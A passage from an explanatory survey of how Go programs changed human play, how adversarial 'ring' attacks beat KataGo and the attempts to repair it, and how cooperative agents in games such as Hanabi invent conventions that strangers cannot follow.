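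Beheim suggests that the way players are connected helps explain the change. There were about half as many players in the early 1980s as today. Beheim treated every game as a link between two players and used an algorithm to find groups who mostly played one another. There were many small groups after the war, and later a few very large ones. Small groups with some contact can develop their own ideas and still exchange them, while in a large, closely connected community everyone may soon settle on the same moves. This explanation fits the data, but the data come from a single history in which the internet, game databases and international tournaments also changed.

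Openings became moderately more diverse around 2016. The divergence measure spiked in 2018 and then returned to its earlier level. A similar spike appeared in moves 3 to 5. The map of 50-move openings gained no new clusters. Beheim concludes that programs changed openings less than either the New Openings movement or the losses of the mid-twentieth century did.

### Earlier novelty and better moves

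Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, found a much larger change. They analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

They scored each move with a Decision Quality Index,

DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move),

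where KataGo estimates both win rates. If KataGo's choice gives the player a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 49%, the score is 97. Quality stayed almost flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The Novelty Index measures how early a game departs from all earlier games in the database. It equals 60 minus the number of the first move at which the game's sequence matches no earlier game, so a game that departs at move 10 scores 50 and one that departs at move 16 scores 44. The index tends to fall over time because each new game adds sequences that later games can repeat, but it rose sharply after the programs arrived.

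Shin and colleagues then used a regression to connect the two, comparing moves by type and period while controlling for the player and how far into the game the move came. The table gives the average difference in quality from an ordinary move played before the programs appeared, in percentage points of win rate.

| | Before the programs | After the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.60 |
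| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and ordinary moves by 0.60. The difference is the paper's headline figure of 0.515. After 2016, novel moves were still about 0.09 points worse than ordinary ones on average, but they had previously been more than half a point worse. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement or both came from the same training.

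Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorized the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still improved. Players also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is in a position nobody has seen before, and on moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would no longer help.

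When the team counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, these too came earlier in the game after 2016. The team then added 600,000 moves from simulated games between programs to the database, dating them to just before superhuman programs arrived. If players had been copying such games, many of their novel moves would no longer have counted as new, but the results hardly changed.

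These tests make it unlikely that players were reciting whole games. They are worse at detecting players who learned short corner sequences and used them in new surroundings. A player who knows three sequences for each of the four corners can combine them in 81 ways, even without varying the order of play. Most of the resulting whole-board positions would be new to the database, although the player had learned only a few new sequences.

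### How both studies can be right

Players can keep the same families of openings and experiment earlier within them. For example, if every game began with the same two moves, but games went from departing from the record at move 10 to departing at move 6, Beheim's diversity would stay at 1 while the Novelty Index would rise from 50 to 54.

The studies also compare different periods. Shin and colleagues compared the years after 2016 with the steady decades before, while Beheim could compare them with the 1930s. Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, and Beheim's continue to 2024, after the pace of change had slowed.

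Beheim also found signs of narrowing within one family of openings, those with 4-4 stones in neighboring corners. Professionals developed many continuations during the internet years, but this variety shrank again after the programs arrived. Beheim's trees of continuations include only the popular branches, so individual games could still depart from the record early.

### What players learned from

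*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used the timing of two events to investigate how professionals learned. AlphaGo's match in March 2016 showed people a strong program's moves. The release of Leela Zero, an open-source program, in October 2017 let them enter any position and see the program's estimates and planned replies.

The study covered 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, and measured how much win probability each move lost compared with Leela Zero's choice. The average loss was 3.5 percentage points per move. It barely changed after AlphaGo's match and fell clearly after Leela Zero's release, mostly in the first 50 moves. Moves 51 to 140 did not visibly improve. Players in military service without access to the programs did not improve.

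The team concluded that people learn more from a program's reasoning than from its actions. Alternatively, they may have learned more because they could analyze as many positions as they liked with the program, while AlphaGo's published games covered only a small number. The study also used Leela Zero to evaluate players' moves, so people who studied with it would score better partly by adopting its preferences. But Shin and colleagues' later study found a similar improvement when it evaluated moves with KataGo instead.

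In Gao's dataset, professionals also agreed with KataGo's choices much more often after 2016 in the first 50 moves, but only slightly more often later in the game. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Players seem to have imitated the programs in opening positions, which repeat often enough to study, and relied on their own judgment after that.

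### Was the early 3-3 invasion new?

The early 3-3 invasion is the move that Go players most associate with the programs. If White has a stone on a 4-4 point, Black can play on the 3-3 point beneath it and take the corner. In return, White gets a wall of stones facing outwards. Players had long used this invasion, but teachers told students to wait until other stones nearby had made the wall less valuable. In its online games against professionals around New Year 2017, AlphaGo sometimes invaded within the first few moves, when the sides were still almost empty.

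The 3-3 invasion was an old joseki, which AlphaGo Zero also found for itself. Its timing went against a rule of thumb, much like the fifth-line stone in AlphaGo's second game against Lee. The continuation is the best candidate for a new idea. The invader used to play two more moves along the second line, which secured the corner but also strengthened the opponent's wall. The programs often leave these moves out and play elsewhere first.

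The measures above cannot show whether professionals had played the invasion this early before. Beheim's statistics cover only the first five moves, and the invasion usually comes later. The Novelty Index compares whole sequences, so it might count an early invasion as novel because of one unusual stone on the other side of the board, even if the corner moves were common. A better test would be to count old games in which a player invaded a lone 4-4 stone within the first 20 moves, then examine how those players continued.

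Other cases suggest that players were more likely to have disapproved of the early invasion than never to have tried it. Fairbairn's search of old games showed this for another AlphaGo move. Go Seigen's criticism in 1996 was enough to end the use of a move with decent results. A rule such as "don't invade too early" can also keep a move rare for generations, leaving few games from which to learn whether the rule is right. If players did disapprove of the early invasion, the programs changed how they valued it, as TD-Gammon did with splitting in backgammon, and added a new way to continue it.

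### More unsettled positions

Changes in style may not show up in the opening. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. It is high when several groups of stones are unsettled at once and a move that helps one affects the others.

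They used KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point and treated the board as a network of stone groups and contested areas. The strength of the link between two of these, i and j, is

w = F(d) · |average of Δᵢ Δⱼ| · √(Eᵢ Eⱼ) / 19.

Δ is the shift in predicted ownership around a group or area when an extra stone is placed at random. The average product of the Δs for two groups or areas is large if their ownership shifts together over several trials. F(d) weakens the link as the distance d between them grows, and E adjusts for factors such as how close a group is to capture and how big a contested area is. The 19 is the width of the board.

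The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, and it grows when many strong links reinforce one another. Two groups joined by a link of 0.5 have a tension of 0.5. Three groups, each linked to both others at 0.5, have a tension of 1. Cerioli and colleagues compared periods by adding up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

Tension in professional games stayed about level from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016 to 2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level. The study links the start of the rise to early search programs such as Crazy Stone. This seems doubtful, because professionals had little reason to copy the style of a program that still needed a large handicap to beat them in 2008. Each four-year period also includes only about 150 games, so a change in the mix of players or tournaments could affect the results.

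The peak in tension after AlphaGo's match is easier to connect with programs. Greater skill alone doesn't explain it, because tension falls as skill rises across ranks. Beginners create a lot of tension by fighting at close quarters, while stronger players settle their groups more efficiently. Modern professionals' games have more tension than those of their predecessors. They are also closer to the programs' games when Cerioli and colleagues plot them by the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones.

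The team interprets this as better coordination across the whole board. But the shift came mainly from more captures, and modern professionals also play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, so some of the extra tension could come from more fighting. The games also remain harder for people than for programs. In close games, 4.4% of professionals' moves lost more than three points, compared with 2.1% for programs in computer tournaments.

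### Does studying with one program make players alike?

If everyone asks the same program for advice, they may end up playing the same way. This is hard to test in Go because openings were already becoming less varied before the programs arrived. Chess provides better evidence, although it comes from amateurs.

*Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied 52,000 people on the chess site Lichess, where players can ask a strong program to review a finished game. Groups that had used the reviews more chose from a narrower set of openings, and individual players became more likely to repeat an opening they had used recently. This was especially true of stronger players. But people who ask for reviews may differ from those who don't, so the study also looked at 42 updates to the site between 2020 and 2023.

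Of these updates, 24 concerned the review feature and 18 did not. Riedl and Bogert compared the variety of openings across the site in the 15 days before and after each update. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after updates to the review feature and rose by 0.19 after the others. It didn't change significantly around 100 randomly chosen dates.

The design is better than a simple comparison of users and non-users, but the fall is only just statistically significant. With a 30-day window, the fall was larger, at 0.27 standard deviations. Riedl and Bogert identified the relevant updates by searching the release notes for the word "analysis", so some may be minor fixes that changed nobody's habits. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) also link AI with greater knowledge but less diversity.

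Go players can take up new moves and become more alike at the same time. A program may lead players to try a move their teachers warned against, and if all of them adopt it, their play becomes more similar.

### Do machine discoveries last?

Professionals' games can't show whether people would have found the same ideas without programs. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2026). Youngblood and colleagues summarized this experiment.

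The 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of nodes joined by links, which paid between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early on to reach the links worth 400, but most participants took the best immediate reward. Each network was new, so participants had to learn the general strategy and couldn't memorize a route.

The experiment had 30 populations of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. The programs had practiced on 1,000 networks, while people had time for six. Everyone in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing alone. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones.

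In the all-human populations, only one person found the best strategy, and that person passed it on to four others. In all 15 populations that started with programs, people in the next generation learned the strategy. It survived through every generation in nine of those populations and died out in the other six. Learners in the first generation after the programs chose a program as their model 90% of the time, and every player in the last generation was linked to a program through a chain of models.

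People in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than those in the human-only populations in the first generation after the programs, but about 229 more in the last generation. When asked to write down their approach, 30% to 50% of people in the mixed populations described the strategy of accepting losses, so many had understood it and weren't only copying moves.

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery lasts if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works. In their computer simulation, programs helped only when learners copied the most successful player, and the discovery did not spread when learners chose whom to copy at random. Thomas Eisenmann, one of the lead authors, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that people can develop and preserve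 new skills if they can understand what a machine has found.

In the experiment, everyone could see from the scores that the strategy was better, and it was easy to explain in a sentence. A Go move is harder to evaluate because its benefit may appear only 100 moves later, and the player who makes it can still lose. KataGo and similar programs help by giving each move a win rate. The puzzle was also new, so the result shows that people rarely found the strategy in a few minutes, but they may already have known the idea of accepting a loss for a later gain.

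### Human evolution and self-play compared

Human Go and self-play share some patterns. Players find an answer to a popular opening, and another replaces it. Old ideas can also return. The opening in which the players take 4-4 points in opposite corners vanished in Japan's Edo period (1603–1868) and came back in the late twentieth century with new continuations. Beheim also found that professionals have recently switched faster between 3-4 and 4-4 openings. The switching could be a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, or fashion among openings of about equal strength.

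People choose moves for reasons that are absent from self-play training. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, modeled 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019. In their baseline model, players choose moves in proportion to how often they were played the year before, so a move played in 60% of last year's games should appear in about 60% of this year's. They then looked for departures from this pattern.

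Some moves spread as if players were imitating top grandmasters or copying moves with good results. Others gained popularity while they were rare, perhaps because opponents had not prepared for them. A self-play program has no admired players to imitate, and it gains little from surprise because its opponent is a copy of itself that plays the same openings.

Human players can look up an opening that nobody has played for a century, while a program that trains only against its latest version can lose skills it no longer needs. But people record only some of their games and consult old ones selectively. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, about 40 times as many as Beheim's database contains from four centuries of human play.

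McGrath and colleagues found that people's first moves in chess became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied. Human play in Go has changed in both directions, with bursts of variety followed by long periods of narrowing.

Despite these differences, people and programs have converged on many of the same moves. Beheim argues that programs which learned without human games act as a natural experiment, and that they mostly confirmed the opening families people had already developed. Beheim's own data support this only indirectly. The analysis leaves out every game that a program played, so it shows only that people who could study with programs kept those openings.

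*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* provides more direct evidence from human games played over the past 300 years. The players' moves agreed more and more often with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and the agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Players could have copied programs after 2017, but before then they were getting closer, on their own, to moves that self-play would later find.

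## Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Professionals and self-play programs now agree on many Go moves, but comparing their games can't reveal a winning strategy that neither plays. A more direct way to look for one is to train an opponent solely to beat a particular program.

### Training an attacker

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a version of KataGo, so that it stopped learning, and trained a second program, the attacker, to beat it. The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played all its games against the frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

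The team also changed the attacker's search to take the opponent's replies from KataGo's network. In ordinary self-play, a program predicts those replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. Suppose a move sets a trap with only one escape, and KataGo's network plays the escape 5% of the time. An ordinary search would soon concentrate on the escape and reject the move, while the attacker's search would rate the move highly. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it had no access to the weights.

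The attacker began with random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first played early, weak versions. It moved on to a stronger version when it won more than half its games. Once it reached the newest network, the team gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first attacker won through a scoring technicality. Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, an area containing enemy stones doesn't count as territory. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo's network estimated that it was about 134 points ahead, so KataGo passed. The attacker passed too, and KataGo lost by 86 points on average. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. The team then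 barred KataGo from passing early, which completely defeated the attacker. They trained a new attacker against the patched program.

### The ring

The second attacker won by capturing stones. A group's "liberties" are the empty points that an opponent must fill to capture it.

In one typical game, the attacker played White and began a small group in one quarter of the board at move 20. By normal standards the group was dead. KataGo's stones surrounded it in a connected ring. From move 74, the attacker gradually surrounded the ring from outside, while KataGo mostly played elsewhere. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189. After that the ring could not escape, and the attacker won by capturing it. In games like this, KataGo usually estimated its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

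Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs about 128 simulations per move to beat any human. The attacker won most of its games even when KataGo searched far more than that.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The team also had KataGo search five positions in which it had made its losing mistake, using a billion simulations for each. It chose a losing move in all five.

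The attacker needed about a million games, less than 2% of the 57 million in KataGo's training. It used a larger share of the computing, at most 14%, because games take more computing when KataGo searches deeply. An earlier version that used about half as much computing won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

A strong human would not normally lose this way. Wang and colleagues think that even a player with a few months' experience might find the moves that save the ring. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the attacker, which settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, on the online server KGS. Amateurs therefore beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, in a non-transitive loop.

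David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone around the ring without detecting when it has returned to the start. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly and judge the ring to be very safe. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that changing the color of one stone to break a ring could alter KataGo's evaluation dramatically, even when the change barely affected the score and left the best move the same. The test suggests that the ring shape causes the error but doesn't confirm that the network double-counts.

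### How the attack developed and spread

Early in training, the attacker won through various miscounts with no clear pattern. About 40% of the way through, it got KataGo to build large groups with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could capture at once. This rarely worked when KataGo used search, because search revealed the danger a move or two ahead. Rings appeared soon afterwards. Near the end, the attacker set traps that became inescapable at least three moves before the capture, and it began to beat KataGo even when KataGo used search. As in hide-and-seek, a stronger opponent pushed the learner to its next strategy, though here the researchers strengthened the opponent by increasing KataGo's search.

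Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned the method without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on KGS, which was based on KataGo, and also won after giving that program three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs with ring attacks.

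The trained attacker did worse against programs it had not trained against. Without further training, it won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero while the program was running 100,000 simulations per move, probably because a person who understands the idea can adapt it.

In a forum discussion titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter called the title misleading, because people were using a strategy that a KataGo-style algorithm had found with a lot of computation. The objection is fair, because professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness. Ring-shaped groups were known to confuse Go programs, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce them reliably.

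The attack uses old ideas in a new way. Go players have always surrounded groups that were surrounding others, and they can explain every step of the attack. It does not hold up against strong play, since any competent player can stop it. It is useful only against opponents that share KataGo's weakness, much as box surfing is useful only in one simulator.

### Three attempts at a repair

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within six months, the original attacker lost all 400 test games against a version of KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations.

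In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two defenses of their own. The table shows some of the new attackers' results. The last column gives the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was developed from, as a share of the computation used to train the defending program.

| Defending program | Type of attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
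|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | Ring with many stones under threat | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New program with a transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

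The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is surprising because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

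In the first of their own repairs, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. In each retraining, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon beat that attacker more than 95% of the time, but each new attacker found another kind of ring. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, which hardly matters to a human defender. The retraining also made KataGo weaker overall, and the final version lost 66% of its games against the version they had started with.

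The repair made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help.

The second repair changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighboring areas, so it might judge large rings badly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker still won 2.5% of its games against it, and a retrained version won 78%. The retrained attacker's compute looks very large relative to the new program's because the new program took little compute to train and the attacker's figure includes the compute used to train the original attacker.

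Another group tried a hybrid of the two designs. It was stronger than a similar convolutional network and more resistant to ring positions, but still vulnerable.

In September 2026, KataGo's developers wrote on its training site that training on new transformer models was fast and healthy. These models are much stronger than the small one Tseng and colleagues built, so that experiment doesn't show whether they can be beaten in the same way. It is still not known how to make a top Go program safe against every ring.

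### Why self-play missed it

KataGo's self-play training did not find the ring attack in 57 million games, but a similar learning algorithm found it in one million, using a much smaller network than KataGo's. This suggests that the learning method could find the strategy, and that KataGo missed it because of the opponents it trained against.

Playing a copy of itself is a poor way for KataGo to find its blind spots. If a ring forms in a self-play game, the player who could attack it also judges it to be safe and plays elsewhere, so the ring survives and the network learns that rings are safe. The random noise in training helps little, because it tests single odd moves, while the attack needs dozens of moves that look bad until the last few. After showing that convolution wasn't the cause of the weakness, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely one, since playing only an equal that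 reasons in the same way may discourage exploration.

Better opponents alone may not be enough, though. Over the nine rounds, KataGo faced a series of opponents that built rings, but it still didn't learn the general rule that a ring is an ordinary group with a limited number of liberties. Tseng and colleagues therefore blame a lack of variety in training and a failure to generalize from the attacks the network has seen. They suggest finding attacks with less computing, since training the attackers took 18 times as much as retraining KataGo, or using methods such as PSRO that build a population of opponents. AlphaStar's exploiters played a similar role in StarCraft.

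The attacker had advantages that ordinary self-play lacks. It could query its opponent's network, and the researchers blocked the passing trick; otherwise, it might never have learned another strategy. Self-play has to find a strategy that works against an opponent that is also improving, which is harder than beating a fixed one.

The weakness matters little for the studies that used KataGo to judge human openings, because rings are very rare in normal play. But a strong program's low rating of an unusual move is weaker evidence that the move is bad if the program trained on few positions like the resulting one.

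### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo with ring attacks years earlier, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, which describes Shin as the first human to defeat it, can be right only about formal matches.

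*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, reports that Shin had two handicap stones in every game, worth a lead of about 17 points. Shin also had five hours of thinking time, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move by KataGo, according to 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*. Shin played the second game more cautiously, opening with the Flying Dagger, a joseki so large that it settles much of the board early. This helps a player who is ahead, because the opponent has fewer open areas in which to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that defeat had seemed likely at one point. Shin won by 4.5 points, and then won the third game by 11.5.

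The joseki's full name includes that of Mi Yuting, a Chinese professional, but this doesn't show whether a person or a program found it first. It grew out of the early 3-3 invasion, which AlphaGo made popular, at a time when professionals were already learning from programs. KataGo did not master it through ordinary self-play. Wang and colleagues report that some of its variations depend on unusual moves, and that KataGo's training needed a large collection of them added by hand. Shin was therefore using a sequence that people had helped the program learn.

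Shin's wins don't show that KataGo has a blind spot like the ring. If the two stones were worth 17 points, Shin lost about 12 of those points in the second game and about 5 in the third, so KataGo outplayed Shin even in the games it lost. Part of that loss may have been deliberate, because a player who is ahead can give up points to keep the position simple. The match suggests that KataGo is around two stones stronger than the best human under these time limits. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and they provide little evidence about a game on equal terms. In an interview with the Korean news site Edaily (이데일리), *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), Shin credited the comeback to playing in a personal style instead of imitating AI, and hoped to try again from a less favorable position.

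## Cooperative games and the conventions agents invent

A move that the other player does not understand can win a game of Go, but it usually hurts both players when they share a reward, because a signal only helps if the partner knows what it means. Agents that train together can develop signals and divide up the work, as the hiders did in hide-and-seek. But two copies of one program may settle on signals that no other partner understands.

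### Four places to meet

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. In its game, two agents are on a field with four equally good landmarks, and both earn 2 points if they end up at the same one.

Early in training, each agent goes to each landmark about a quarter of the time. Suppose one agent happens to go west 28% of the time and to each of the other three landmarks 24% of the time. Its partner then earns 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 points on average by going west and 0.48 by going to any other landmark, so training pushes the partner west. That makes going west more rewarding for the first agent too, and before long both always go west. If the first agent had happened to go south more often, both would have ended up going south. Meeting at any of the four landmarks is a Nash equilibrium, and the rules reward all four equally.

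Agents from the same run therefore earn 2 points every time. If separate runs are equally likely to settle on each landmark, two agents from different runs meet one time in four and average 0.5 points.

Researchers measure this loss by comparing two scores. The self-play score is what agents earn with the partner they trained with, and the cross-play score is what they earn with a partner from another run. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of runs A and B as

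½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

where J is the average reward and the small number is the seat each agent takes. A large gap between the two scores means that the agents rely on conventions that only their own run shares.

Teiletche and colleagues ran self-play twenty times on the landmark game, in five groups of four. A group covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, and in one group all four runs went west. They call this mode collapse. But four random picks would cover 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴), or about 2.7 landmarks on average, so the group average isn't evidence that self-play is more likely to settle on some landmarks than others. Repeating self-play is a haphazard way to collect conventions because nothing steers a new run away from the conventions that earlier runs reached.

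### Secret codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who win or lose together. The deck has five colors with cards numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to play each color in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out every card of one color or number in a partner's hand. The third misplayed card ends the game.

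Hints are limited in the card game Hanabi, so players give them extra meaning. If partners agree to point out a color only when the card is safe to play, "this card is green" also means "play it". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, found that learning programs developed "extremely brittle" strategies that were unreliable with unfamiliar teammates.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how brittle the conventions agents invent are. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random start, and then paired agents from different runs.

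| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good when agents play only with their training partners. In one pair of self-play agents that had not trained together, the first used a hint of the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

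Nobody programmed this code or showed the agents human games, and it is hard to imagine a human pair using it. It also helps agents that share it reach a near-perfect score. The code is new, but it is a poor discovery because the training run settled on it arbitrarily from among many similar codes. A color hint could tell the partner to play or discard any one of five cards, which makes ten possible instructions, and there are 30,240 ways to assign a different instruction to each of the five colors.

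A new Go strategy can work against any strong opponent, but a convention is useful only among players who share it, so a new convention can be useless to everyone else.

### Removing arbitrary signals

Other-play, the method in the table, stops agents from using signals that depend on arbitrary labels. In each training game, it shuffles the colors separately for each partner, so that the cards one agent sees as blue may appear red to the other. A code in which blue means "discard" then fails, while a code that ignores which color it is can survive. In symbols, training looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximize

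the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ

instead of J(π₁, π₂) alone.

The effect is clearest in a game with ten levers, where two strangers score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play that maximizes its own team's score settles on one of the 1-point levers and never on the 0.9 lever, so partners from different runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-play shuffles the 1-point levers, which makes them indistinguishable, so every run chooses the 0.9 lever and every pair scores 0.9.

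The designer has to tell other-play which labels are interchangeable, and it does not eliminate every private code. One agent used every color hint, whatever the color, to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colors does not change that meaning. Used alone, the extra task of predicting whether their own cards are safe to play improved agents' cross-play more than other-play did. The task encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards.

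Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% for teams with the self-play agent. The test was small, but both agents played the same decks, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks.

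Partners from different runs of the same code might cooperate well only because one team wrote that code. Wolski and colleagues checked this by training other-play agents with eleven versions of the code in another cooperative game, Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different ones. For this method and game at least, partners from separate runs are a fair substitute for partners from separate teams.

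*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes conventions altogether and then reintroduces them step by step. Its simplest example has two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or quit for 1 point. Bob then either guesses, which earns the team 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or quits for half a point.

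Self-play agents learn a code such as "light on means cat" and earn 10 points. About half of the runs learn the opposite code, so partners from different runs earn 10 points if their codes match and lose 10 if they don't, for an average of about zero.

An off-belief learner interprets every past action as if a random player had made it, but expects sensible play from then on. A random Alice would switch the light on equally often for a cat and a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light. If she removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet whatever her reasons were. Every run finds this solution, which earns the team 10 − 5 = 5.

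The method can repeat this process, so that a level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had made them, a level-3 agent as if a level-2 agent had, and so on. The last column of the table gives Hanabi scores for games played with a program that imitates human players.

| Method | Training partner | Partner from another run | Imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
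| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 points without any conventions, so the codes that self-play agents invent add only about three points. Those codes lower the score by far more than that when the agents play with partners they didn't train with.

### Human conventions that agents find and miss

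Researchers can also compare the levels of off-belief learning with human play. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, calculated the chance that each played card would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and then subtracted the actual failure rate. If cards would be expected to fail 40% of the time but fail only 1% of the time, the gap is 39 percentage points, and the players are probably using information that the hints do not literally contain.

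The gap was 1.6 points for level-1 agents, 21.7 for level-5 agents, and 26.2 for people in 425 games from an online Hanabi site. It was almost identical for people (40.9) and level-5 agents (40.3) when they played a card immediately after a partner pointed out its color. Both groups treated a color hint as an instruction to play. The agents rediscovered this convention without seeing any human games.

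The agents missed the finesse, a convention in which one player hints at a card and the partner responds by playing a different card from an agreed place in the hand. When people played a card that had received no hint, right after a color hint about another card, they failed 5.7% of the time, compared with the 69.6% expected from the literal content of the hints alone. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays.

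Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be unable to express the finesse, since it always interprets a hint as a simpler player would. Ordinary self-play has no such restriction, so its agents might invent something similar. The human players also learned from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. Casual players may not know the finesse either.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

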